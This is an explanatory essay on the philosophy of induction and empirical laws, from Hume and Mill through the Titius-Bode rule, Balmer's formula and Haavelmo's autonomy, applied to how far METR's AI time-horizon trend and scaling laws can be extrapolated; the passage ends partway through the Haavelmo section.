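# Observed regularities and their causes in the philosophy of science, and what they imply for trusting AI trend lines

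## What it means to trust a trend without knowing its cause

Philosophers of science call a pattern that holds across many observed cases a *regularity*. For example, metal bars lengthen when heated, and the tide comes in twice a day on most coasts. People know some regularities only from observation and understand others through their causes. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how far anyone can trust either kind beyond the cases already observed. The argument now also matters in practice, because companies, governments and forecasters rely on trend lines to judge how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become.

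Two water tanks on the same site have gauges, and over one day both gauges show the water rising by 2 centimetres an hour. An engineer installed the first tank and knows that a pump fills it with 200 litres an hour. The tank's floor measures 10 square metres, so each hour's water adds a layer 2 centimetres deep. The second tank is an old cistern, and nobody knows where its water comes from. The engineer will probably predict that the water in both will rise another 48 centimetres by this time tomorrow. But for the first tank, she can also say what would change the trend. The rise will stop if the power fails, the pipe bursts or the water reaches the overflow, and it will slow if the tank widens towards the top, even though the pump runs as before. She can add nothing about the cistern except that its water has kept rising so far.

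The steady rise in the cistern is a *phenomenological regularity*, an observed pattern described without reference to what produces it. The term is unrelated to phenomenology, the study of conscious experience. The pump, pipe and tank behind the first gauge, together with their powers and arrangement, make up a *causal structure*. A *mechanism* is a step-by-step account of how such parts produce the pattern, in this case the short calculation with litres and square metres. The *generating conditions* are everything that must stay in place for the pattern to continue, here electricity, an intact pipe, water upstream and straight walls. The forecast for tomorrow is an *extrapolation* because it extends the pattern beyond the range in which it has been observed.

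The cistern, like any other tank, fills because of particular causes and conditions, and the word "phenomenological" means only that people know little about them. People can also know part of the explanation, as when a plumber traces the water to a pipe without finding what feeds the pipe. The engineer's understanding of the pump tells her what to check, but it doesn't keep the power on.

### Exponential growth on a logarithmic axis

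The level in both tanks rises by equal amounts in equal times, but the AI trends discussed here grow by equal factors over equal times, which is called *exponential growth*. Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and doubles every seven months, reaching 20 after seven months, 40 after fourteen and 80 after twenty-one. On an ordinary axis, the steps get bigger (10, then 20, then 40) and the curve bends upwards. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal factors, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 40 and 80, and the four points fall on a straight line.

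In symbols, if the quantity starts at y₀ and doubles once in every period T, its value at time t is

y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), and therefore log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope 1/T. T is the *doubling time*, which is the time between two readings divided by the number of doublings between them. A rise from 10 to 80 in twenty-one months is a factor of eight, or three doublings, so T is seven months.

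When an AI trend is plotted on a logarithmic scale, an error that multiplies every reading by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time can be right even if every value is wrong. But a small error in the slope becomes a large error over a long extrapolation. Over five years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the starting value by about 380, while a doubling time of six months multiplies it by 1,024, even though the two lines differ only slightly in slope on the plot.

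### Scaling laws and capability trend lines

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of internal numbers) to reduce its prediction error. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates this error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. To find one, researchers train a series of models, varying the size or the data by chosen amounts and keeping everything else as constant as they can, then fit a curve to the measured errors.

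*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known AI scaling law to 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. Language models largely drafted this review, under human direction, for the research organisation RAND. The scaling law is a power law, which means that each doubling of an input improves the result by about the same fraction. A pure power law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

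A *capability trend line* is a curve fitted to the best AI scores by release date. Companies release the models behind it when they choose, not as a designed series, and two models a year apart may differ in size, data, training method and surrounding software all at once. Researchers can test a scaling law by training another model with twice the data, but they can't rerun 2023 with half the computing power to see how the trend line would have changed.

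A scaling law is a phenomenological regularity, even though it comes from controlled experiments. Adding data and compute does reduce the error, but the formula doesn't explain how, or why the error follows that particular curve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most discussed capability trend line comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. It tracks the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases this measure on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One very short task is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person three seconds. One of the long tasks is to make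 a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that differ by large factors. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no such timings. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers counted each one as a success or a failure.

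Longer tasks defeat models more often. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to that decline:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which was four to six times shorter. The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of a faster pace towards the end.

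The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. In a note that METR (2026) published, one of the measure's main authors points out that it measures how much sequential human labour an AI can replace with a 50% chance of success, not how long the AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its running results, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

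A time horizon also depends on whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore refers to the time a competent person new to the project would take.

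### What a date stands in for

If models' scores rise steadily with the date, they do so because computing power, data, money and staff have increased over the same months and training methods have improved. The date stands in for all of these changes together, but the passing of time does not itself make a model better at a task such as debugging.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that training compute grows fourfold each year and that every fourfold increase doubles the time horizon. The horizon then doubles once a year. If money gets tight and compute takes two years to grow fourfold, the doubling time rises to two years, even though the link between compute and horizon hasn't changed. The trend could also slow if spending carried on as before but each increase in compute lengthened the horizon by less. Someone who has only the dates and the scores cannot tell these two cases apart. Sarma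 and colleagues estimate that the actual training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of roughly four to six a year since 2010.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also point out, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, that METR estimates each model's time horizon from tasks and attempts alone and adds the release date only when it plots the results. They therefore call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". I think this gives us reason both to trust the trend and to doubt it.

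The estimation method does not force the points onto a line, which is a reason to take the pattern seriously, but it gives no reason why the next point should fall there.

### Three questions about one line

People who argue over a plot like METR's often fail to separate three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether the pattern is real, whether it will continue, and what would make it stop.

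Whether the pattern is real depends on measurements already made. Nguyen and Fithian note that writers have compared METR's plot to Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and to the Keeling Curve (the record of rising carbon dioxide in the air). Those two plots show directly measured physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that other analysts can redo. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) did so in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend line would shift while its slope barely changed. One possible bias remains untested. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger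 people, in which case the slope itself could be wrong.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different weakness when they reanalysed the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection (2026). Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both jumps are tenfold and cover the same distance on the plot's logarithmic axis, so equal distances on that axis need not mean equal gains in ability.

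A pattern can also be real for one kind of work and unproven for another. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

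A good fit to past data does not settle whether the pattern will continue in cases nobody has seen. METR reports that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. It sets aside the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of such a curve hardly constrains where the ceiling lies. For example, if one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and another starts the same way but follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, they stand at 32 and 31 after five years, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after thirteen at 8,192 and about 890.

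Error bars do not make up for not knowing a trend's cause. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when a model could complete tasks of one working month. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the difference between their tasks and real work, which they say account for most of their uncertainty.

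What would make the pattern stop depends on the conditions that produce it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents, and later automating AI research itself, would more likely speed the trend up. Limits on compute growth could slow it, though better algorithms could offset part of the slowdown. These are claims about causes, so timing the human professionals more carefully would neither confirm nor refute them.

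Someone can answer one of the three questions without being able to answer the others. The owner of the cistern may be certain that the gauge is right, and willing to bet on tomorrow's level, but have no idea what would stop the water rising. The engineer knows exactly what would stop her pump, but she still cannot say whether the power will fail tonight.

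## Induction and empirical laws from Hume to Mill, 1739 to 1846

The engineer and the owner of the cistern both expect tomorrow to be like today. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reasoning supports such an expectation, and he concluded that none does, even for someone who understands how pumps work. About a century later the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked a more practical question, which was how far to trust one pattern compared with another.

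### Hume's argument

Hume made his case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again, more readably, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Philosophers now call the difficulty he found the *problem of induction*. Induction is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones.

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume starts by separating what people can know by thought alone from what they can learn only by observation. People can work out by thought alone that three times five is half of thirty, and anyone who denies it contradicts himself. Someone who says that the sun will not rise tomorrow, by contrast, is probably wrong but does not contradict himself.

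Hume argued that people infer what they have not seen from what they have seen by reasoning about causes and effects. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has a letter from him and knows how letters come about. Hume thought this knowledge of causes comes only from experience. Adam, on his first day, could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him. Someone who had never seen a collision could not deduce what one billiard ball will do to another, because he could just as easily imagine both balls stopping.

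But experience covers only the cases people have observed. If bread nourished someone last week, he needs a further premise to conclude that a similar-looking loaf will nourish him today. In the corresponding section of the *Treatise*, *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume states this premise as the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". He then looks for possible support for it and finds only two candidates.

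No logical proof can show that the course of nature will stay the same, because a change in it involves no contradiction. Anyone can picture something that looks like snow but tastes of salt or burns like fire, or trees that flourish in December and wither in June.

The other candidate, experience, provides only a circular argument. Concluding that nature will probably stay uniform because it has been uniform so far is another inference from the past to the future, and it already assumes that nature will stay uniform.

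In the *Treatise* Hume argues that appealing to a power behind a pattern does not justify expecting the pattern to continue. If bread nourishes because it has some power to nourish, the effect will follow wherever that power is present. Hume grants, for the sake of argument, that the power exists, but last week's meals show only that last week's loaves had it. We have only past experience to tell us that the next loaf of the same appearance has it too, or that this loaf will keep it until tomorrow, and relying on that experience raises the same question again, without end. The engineer is therefore no better off here than the owner of the cistern, because although she has looked inside her system, she knows only from past cases that current turns a motor and that a steel pipe holds water.

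Hume concluded that when two things have always gone together, seeing one makes us expect the other without any reasoning. For example, a child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles without following a subtle proof.

### What the argument leaves open

Hume still accepted the authority of experience. He wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute it, and that as an agent he was quite satisfied. But he wanted to know what inference from experience rests on, and he could not find out.

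The argument also gives no reason to doubt one regularity more than another, because it applies equally to all of them. A critic who objects to a forecast on the grounds that the past does not guarantee the future could object to every forecast in the same way. That includes his own prediction that the trend will break, which also relies on what trends have done before. To show that the cistern is a worse bet than the pump, he needs a reason that applies to the cistern but not to the pump.

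Hume noticed that people trust some patterns more than others. He remarked that eggs look alike, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same, and that people rely firmly on a result only after a long run of uniform trials. This suggests that the more often a pattern has held, the more one may trust it. Mill used the example of the sunrise to show why the number of past cases is not enough.

### Why Mill kept empirical laws close to home

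In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), Mill called an observed uniformity an *empirical law* if it presumably follows from simpler laws but nobody has yet shown how. The regular return of eclipses was an empirical law when early astronomers discovered it through long observation, and it stopped being one when the general laws of celestial motion explained it. Another example, still unexplained in Mill's day, was that an alloy is harder than the metals in it.

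Mill held that people should not rely on an empirical law beyond the time, place and circumstances in which they have observed it. His reason was that most regularities depend partly on the laws by which causes act and partly on how the causes happen to be arranged, which he called their *collocation*. The planets, for example, travel in ellipses because the Sun attracts them and because each started out with a motion of its own. A different proportion between the attraction and the starting motion would have produced different ellipses, or circles, or parabolas. Mill thought that the laws of causes hold everywhere, but he could find no law in how the materials and forces of the universe are distributed.

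Someone who has only the observed pattern cannot tell how much of it depends on laws and how much on a collocation, or what the collocation is. Past cases show that the right arrangement existed then and there, but they give no assurance about anywhere else. In Mill's example, coal beds on Earth lie on certain kinds of rock, but that is no reason to expect the same on the Moon, supposing the Moon has coal. The limit on circumstances follows in the same way, because someone who doesn't know the causes cannot foresee which new circumstance will interfere with them.

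But Mill trusted some empirical laws more than others. He thought the sequence of stages by which a seedling becomes a tree was fairly safe to rely on, even while its first cause was unknown, because the stages look like the growing effect of a single process. He trusted the order of rock strata much less, because it looked to him like an accident of arrangement. So even a rough idea of the kind of cause at work affects how much a pattern deserves trust.

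How people found the pattern also matters. If they have only collected cases and noted what the cases share (Mill's Method of Agreement), they cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Night has always followed day, but day does not cause night, because the Earth's rotation in sunlight produces both. To find a cause, they have to compare two situations that differ in only one circumstance (Mill's Method of Difference) or deduce the pattern from laws they already know.

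### The sunrise tomorrow and in twenty thousand years

Mill's chapter *Of The Extension Of Derivative Laws To Adjacent Cases* deals with the obvious objection that everybody expects the sun to rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow lies outside the period anyone has observed. It considers what allows this expectation.

The sunrise is a *derivative law*, meaning that it follows from more basic laws and an arrangement of causes. People know these causes, a shining Sun and an opaque, turning Earth, and both will last until something destroys or counteracts them. Mill reckoned that people had watched for some five thousand years and that nothing had noticeably weakened either cause. For the Sun not to rise tomorrow, something that has had no noticeable effect in all that time would have to become strong enough within a day to destroy or counteract one of them.

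Mill considered how the sun could fail to rise tomorrow. A single cause might have been building up slowly, but no known cause of that kind grows from imperceptible to immense overnight. An object might be about to arrive from an unobserved region of space. Or several causes might combine for the first time, though such combinations must be very rare if this one has not occurred in five thousand years. He concluded that tomorrow's sunrise is so probable that nobody could distinguish it from a certainty.

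He reached a different conclusion about a day twenty thousand years from now, using the same record and the same causes. Over that span, a cause too weak to notice in five thousand years may build up to something considerable, a distant body has time to reach us, and a rare combination of causes has time to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that some fatal combination has one chance in 10,000 of occurring in any given year. The chance that observers would watch for five thousand years and never see it is about 61%. The chance that it occurs tomorrow is about one in 3.65 million, but the chance that it occurs in the next twenty thousand years is about 86%.

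Five thousand years contain roughly 1.8 million sunrises. That count is the same whether someone asks about tomorrow or a day a million years from now, so counting cases cannot establish how long a pattern will continue.

Mill then considered people who had seen the sun rise for just as long without knowing why. They could still expect it to rise tomorrow, because the unknown causes have evidently lasted until now. But they could not predict as far ahead as people who know the causes. They would know only that the effect had never failed, and could not check whether the causes showed any sign of decay or whether anything already in existence was going to stop those causes from operating.

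His illustration is a bedridden man who lives within earshot of Niagara Falls but has never seen them. The man might suppose that the sound will last for ever. If he knew that it comes from water pouring over a rock barrier and wearing it away, he could estimate when it will end. Knowing the cause would rightly make him less confident that the sound will last for ever.

Mill's reasoning about tomorrow suits things that repeat. Each sunrise leaves the Sun and the Earth almost exactly as they were. But the water in the cistern gets closer to the overflow pipe every hour, and after weeks with no sign of slowing, the rise can stop within a minute. Mill would presumably have called this a meeting of two causes, the inflow and the overflow pipe. That they haven't met so far doesn't show that a meeting is improbable, because the rising water brings it about. When a quantity keeps growing, even tomorrow's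 circumstances can differ from any that have been observed.

Mill was stricter about extending empirical laws to new places than to new times. A cause that exists today will go on existing unless something destroys it, but it may not exist elsewhere. He therefore thought a law could be extended to a new place only if the same individual cause probably acts there too. For example, all known planets rotate, which suggests a single origin, perhaps the one described in Laplace's theory of how the solar system formed. Mill wrote that a cause that acted at both ends of the system probably acted everywhere between them, "and probably somewhat beyond", so a newly discovered planet very likely rotates as well.

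### The Titius-Bode rule

Three years after Mill's book came out, astronomers did discover another planet, and its distance from the Sun put a well-known empirical law to the test. Johann Daniel Titius had added the law to a book he was translating in 1766, and Johann Elert Bode made it famous from 1772. Start with 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, doubling each time after the 3. Add 4 to each number and divide by 10. The results are close to the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance of the Earth. From Venus outwards, the formula is

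d = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury needs an exception. The next step inwards, n = −1, would place it at 0.55 AU, so the rule simply drops the second term and gives 0.4.

| Body | Discovered | n | Rule (AU) | Actual (AU) | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | before the rule | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | before the rule | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
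| Earth | before the rule | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Mars | before the rule | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.77 | +1% |
| Jupiter | before the rule | 4 | 5.2 | 5.20 | 0% |
| Saturn | before the rule | 5 | 10.0 | 9.58 | +4% |
| Uranus | 1781 | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 7 | 38.8 | 30.07 | +29% |

The fit to the six planets then known proves little, because Titius already knew their distances. He also had to leave a gap at 2.8 AU, where nobody had seen a planet. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus, almost exactly at the next distance in the series. Bode urged astronomers to search the gap, and Germans formed associations to do so, as William Whewell recounts in his *History of the Inductive Sciences*. Ceres was later discovered there, as the series predicted.

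### What an observer in 1845 could reasonably have believed

By the start of 1845 the distances of Uranus and Ceres had both fitted the rule, though nobody had designed it to fit them. In that part of the series each distance is nearly double the one before. If each body could have been at any distance, with ranges that span the same ratio equally likely, then by a rough calculation Uranus would have come as close as it did to one of the rule's distances about one time in 17, and Ceres about one time in 26. The chance of both is roughly one in 450. An observer had good reason to think that the matches were more than luck.

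He also had reasons for caution. By 1807 astronomers had found three more bodies in the same gap, which should have held one planet. Vesta orbits at 2.36 AU, so the rule's figure of 2.8 is nearly 19% too large for it. Counting Ceres as a success while leaving out Vesta is cherry-picking. Some astronomers suggested that all four were pieces of a single broken planet, an idea that Whewell called very bold. The astronomer John Herschel, William's son, wrote in 1831 that the four new bodies departed from the general pattern of the other planets.

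In the same book, the *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy*, Herschel had warned against the kind of extrapolation that the next planet would require. Experimenters had found that doubling the pressure on air halved its volume, and they had confirmed this down to a fiftieth of the original volume or less. Herschel argued that the formula could not hold without limit, because air under enough pressure would turn into a liquid. When measurements cover only a small part of the possible range, a formula that fits them will probably mislead anyone who applies it at the extremes.

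No one could explain why the planets should be spaced this way. A believer in the rule could at most suppose that a common origin had somehow set their distances. In 1845 it was sensible to think that the pattern was probably real as far as Uranus and that 38.8 AU was the best single guess for the next planet, but it was not sensible to be confident in that guess.

John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France each used the rule when trying to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its calculated path. According to Whewell, both began by assuming a distance of about 38 AU from the Sun. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin, working from Le Verrier's calculations, found Neptune, whose distance turned out to be only 30 AU. Whewell nonetheless judged that the assumption had been of essential use, and he cited the astronomer George Airy's view that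 investigators should push any plausible theory as far as it will go. The mistake did little harm because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in, and Galle mainly needed to know where in the sky to point his telescope. It would have mattered more to someone calculating how long Neptune takes to go round the Sun, because the rule would have given about 242 years instead of 165.

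The calculation of those years uses a regularity that did hold. Kepler had found that the square of a planet's period, in years, equals the cube of its distance in AU. Put in Neptune's actual distance of 30.07 and the period comes out at 165 years, as it should. The same relation between period and distance governs the moons of Jupiter, which Herschel took as proof that it was "something more" than an empirical rule. By 1845 astronomers could derive it from gravitation, and Whewell found it scarcely conceivable that Uranus or Ceres should have broken Kepler's laws. (Nancy Cartwright would later treat planetary motion itself as the product of an unusually stable arrangement.)

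Mill's account of collocations explains why the two regularities fared so differently. Kepler's relation follows from the way the Sun attracts any planet, wherever it is. The Titius-Bode rule describes how the planets are arranged, which is a collocation, the part of nature in which Mill could find no law. A reader who applied his account strictly would have put very little weight on the rule beyond the known planets. That doubt would have been right about Neptune but wrong about Uranus, whose distance from the Sun matched the rule.

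Mill's permission to go "somewhat beyond" the observed limits is harder to apply. Ceres is an easy case because it lies between Mars and Jupiter, well inside the observed range. Whether Neptune is only "somewhat beyond" the limits depends on how one measures. In the series it is the next term after Uranus, one more doubling, and on a logarithmic axis it is about one ordinary step further along. In plain distance, the rule puts the next planet 19.6 AU beyond Uranus, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Uranus, the outermost planet known in 1845. Mill gave no way to choose between these measures, and the choice involves the puzzle Nelson Goodman would raise a century later about which descriptions of past cases to extend.

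## Which patterns can be projected, 1885 to 1955

In 1885, a Swiss schoolteacher published a numerical rule that nobody could explain but that kept matching new cases. The Titius-Bode rule, also unexplained, had failed in 1846, when Neptune turned out to be far from where the rule put it. Over the seventy years after 1885, three philosophers and an economist worked on what justifies extending a pattern and how to tell which patterns are safe to extend.

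### Balmer's formula

A prism spreads the light of glowing hydrogen into separate lines, each at one sharp wavelength. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström had measured four of them very exactly. In *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885), Johann Jacob Balmer reported that these four wavelengths were 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 3645.6, in ten-millionths of a millimetre. The fractions look irregular until one writes 4/3 as 16/12 and 9/8 as 36/32. The top numbers are then the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each bottom number is 4 less than the top one. The wavelength λ is therefore

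λ = h × m² / (m² − 4), with h = 3645.6 and m = 3, 4, 5, 6.

For m = 3 the formula gives 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562.08, and Ångström had measured 6562.10. The next whole number, m = 7, gives 3969.65. Balmer knew of no line there, so he supposed that either the temperature had been wrong for producing one or the formula did not hold generally. The physicist Eduard Hagenbach then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had already measured this line and several more, in the ultraviolet and in the light of white stars.

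| m | Formula | Measured | Observer | Did Balmer use this line to find the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 | Ångström | yes |
| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 | Ångström | yes |
| 5 | 4340.00 | 4340.10 | Ångström | yes |
| 6 | 4101.30 | 4101.20 | Ångström | yes |
| 7 | 3969.65 | 3969 | Vogel | no |
| 8 | 3888.64 | 3887 | Vogel | no |
| 9 | 3834.98 | 3834 | Vogel | no |
| 10 | 3797.50 | 3795 | Vogel | no |
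| 11 | 3770.24 | 3769 | Vogel | no |

In 1885 there were better reasons to trust Balmer's formula than there had ever been to trust the Titius-Bode rule. Balmer had only one constant to adjust, although he had also searched for the right fractions, while the planetary rule needed two constants and an exception for Mercury. His formula missed Ångström's lines by at most one part in 40,000, but the planetary rule was often several per cent out. All five new lines fitted Balmer's formula, whereas believers in the planetary rule had to set Vesta aside. Hydrogen also produced the same lines in a laboratory tube as in a star, which suggested that the pattern came from hydrogen itself rather than from one particular arrangement, as the spacing of the planets did.

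These are good reasons, but a pattern can have an even better record and still fail. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, recalls that the logician William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1874 about number patterns, some that lasted and some that didn't. One well-known formula, n² + n + 41, produces a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, which is forty successes in a row. At n = 40 it produces 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who rewrites the formula as n × (n + 1) + 41 can predict this failure, because both parts are multiples of 41 when n is 40.

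Balmer extended his formula in two ways. Raising m worked, but replacing the 4 with n² while keeping h the same did not. In this second version, the known lines are the case n = 2, and n = 3 and m = 4 give a line at about 8,333. Nobody had seen any line of the n = 3 series, and Balmer thought producing one would take entirely new conditions of temperature and pressure. Friedrich Paschen found the series in the infrared in 1908, but the line for m = 4 was at about 18,750.

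The Danish physicist Niels Bohr explained the lines in 1913. In his model of the hydrogen atom, the electron can have only certain energies, which he numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it gives off light when it drops from level m to a lower level n. The energy it loses fixes the wavelength:

1/λ = R × (1/n² − 1/m²), and therefore λ = (n²/R) × m² / (m² − n²).

R is a constant that Bohr could calculate from the charge and mass of the electron and other known quantities. For n = 2 this is Balmer's formula, with h equal to 4/R. For n = 3 the number in front becomes 9/R, which is 2.25 times as large, and 2.25 times 8,333 is about 18,750. Balmer had treated h as a constant of hydrogen, but it depends on n. All nine of his lines had n = 2, so fitting them more carefully could not have revealed the mistake. The mistake could also be corrected without a mechanism. Five years before Bohr, Walther Ritz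 predicted the position of Paschen's line by comparing regularities among other spectral lines.

Balmer wrote that only observation could decide whether his formula would also fit lines beyond those already measured. He noted that hydrogen has a second spectrum, whose many lines the formula does not cover, and that the gas might follow an entirely different law at certain pressures and temperatures.

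### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell used the example of a chicken to show how a perfect record can mislead. A man feeds the chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell thought that people who expect the sun to rise tomorrow might be in no better position than the chicken.

He concluded that people should look for better rules. Crude expectations have exceptions, and science tries to replace them with rules that have none. For example, balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions to the rule that unsupported bodies fall, but the laws of motion and gravitation explain both why most things fall and why balloons rise. Similarly, a large object could hit the Earth and stop it turning, which would end sunrises without breaking any law of motion.

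In the chapter *On Induction*, Russell accepted that better rules do not answer Hume, whose argument also applies to the laws of motion. He thought all such reasoning rests on a principle that experience can neither prove nor disprove. According to this principle, the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time, and with enough cases the probability comes as close to certainty as one likes.

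The chicken does not refute the principle, because improbable things sometimes happen. Russell also pointed out that a probability depends on the data someone has. A man who has seen only white swans may reasonably conclude that all swans are probably white. If he also knows that colour varies greatly within many animal species, he should be less confident.

The principle taken alone would make the chicken more confident with every meal and most confident on the morning of its death. It needed other data, such as why people keep chickens, rather than another hundred meals. Someone who knew why would see that each meal fattened the bird and brought its death closer.

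### Reichenbach's defence of projecting frequencies

Russell left a choice between accepting the principle of induction without proof and giving up every expectation about the future. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach offered a third option in 1938, in a text that an anthology later reprinted as *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*. He agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that an inductive conclusion is true, or even that the method will work. But he thought Hume had asked for too much. Suppose a doctor says she does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but that if anything can, the operation can. The patient then has a good reason to have it.

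To make the same case for induction, Reichenbach first had to define its aim, which he took to be finding the *limit* of a frequency. This is the value that the share of successes approaches as the trials continue without end. His rule is to assume that the limit equals the share observed so far and to correct that estimate as new results come in. If a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the rule gives an estimate of one half.

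The rule must succeed if success is possible, and this follows from the definition of a limit. If the share of heads has a limit, then after some toss it always stays within one percentage point of that limit, after a later toss it stays within a tenth of a point, and so on. Someone who keeps projecting the latest observed share will therefore get as close to the limit as she likes and stay that close. Reichenbach admitted that the world may be too disorderly for such limits to exist, and he regarded an inductive conclusion as a wager, the best that anyone can make.

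Reichenbach also admitted that other rules have the same guarantee. One such rule adds 10/n to the observed share of heads after n tosses. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, but after a million tosses it adds only 0.00001. Reichenbach preferred the plain rule because he thought it carried the smallest risk, but he did not consider the choice very important, since all such rules end up at the same value.

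The American philosopher Wesley Salmon tried to supply a firmer reason in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963). He argued that the alternative rules lead to contradictions. For instance, the rule that adds 10/n gives 0.6 for heads and, by the same reasoning, 0.6 for tails, although the two shares must add up to 1.

Neither argument shows how long the wait will be. A series of tosses could begin with a million heads and still have a limit of one half, because no finite beginning affects a limit. Anyone who has to decide by next year needs to know whether the frequency has settled yet, and the guarantee doesn't establish that. The chicken's observed frequency of feeding was 100% for as long as the chicken could have acted on it.

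### Haavelmo's autonomy

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo came to the problem from practice. He wanted to know why the simple relations economists found in their data often predicted well for a while and then broke down. He gave his answer in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). According to Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, economists widely regard *The Probability Approach* as the founding document of modern econometrics, though they have interpreted it in very different ways.

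Haavelmo asks the reader to imagine testing a car on a flat, dry road. A driver can build a very accurate table by pressing the pedal to different depths and noting the top speed each time, and this table may be all she needs to drive at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the car works inside, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo says that such a relation has very little *autonomy*, because it holds only while many other relations also hold, some of them temporary. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they describe what one part of the car does regardless of what happens to the others.

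A simplified example shows how the table fails. At a steady speed, the engine's push equals the air resistance. Suppose one pedal position gives a push of 450 newtons, and the resistance is 0.5 newtons times the square of the speed in metres per second. The car then settles at 30 metres per second, because 0.5 × 30² = 450. If the driver fits a roof box that raises the 0.5 to 0.72, the same pedal position gives only 25 metres per second, and the whole table is wrong. The engine's push hasn't changed, so an engineer who knows the two relations separately can correct one number and recalculate every speed, but the driver has to repeat all her tests. Haavelmo attributed the failure to changes in the car's parts, but a hill or a wet road would also make the table wrong, because the driver did all her tests on flat, dry roads.

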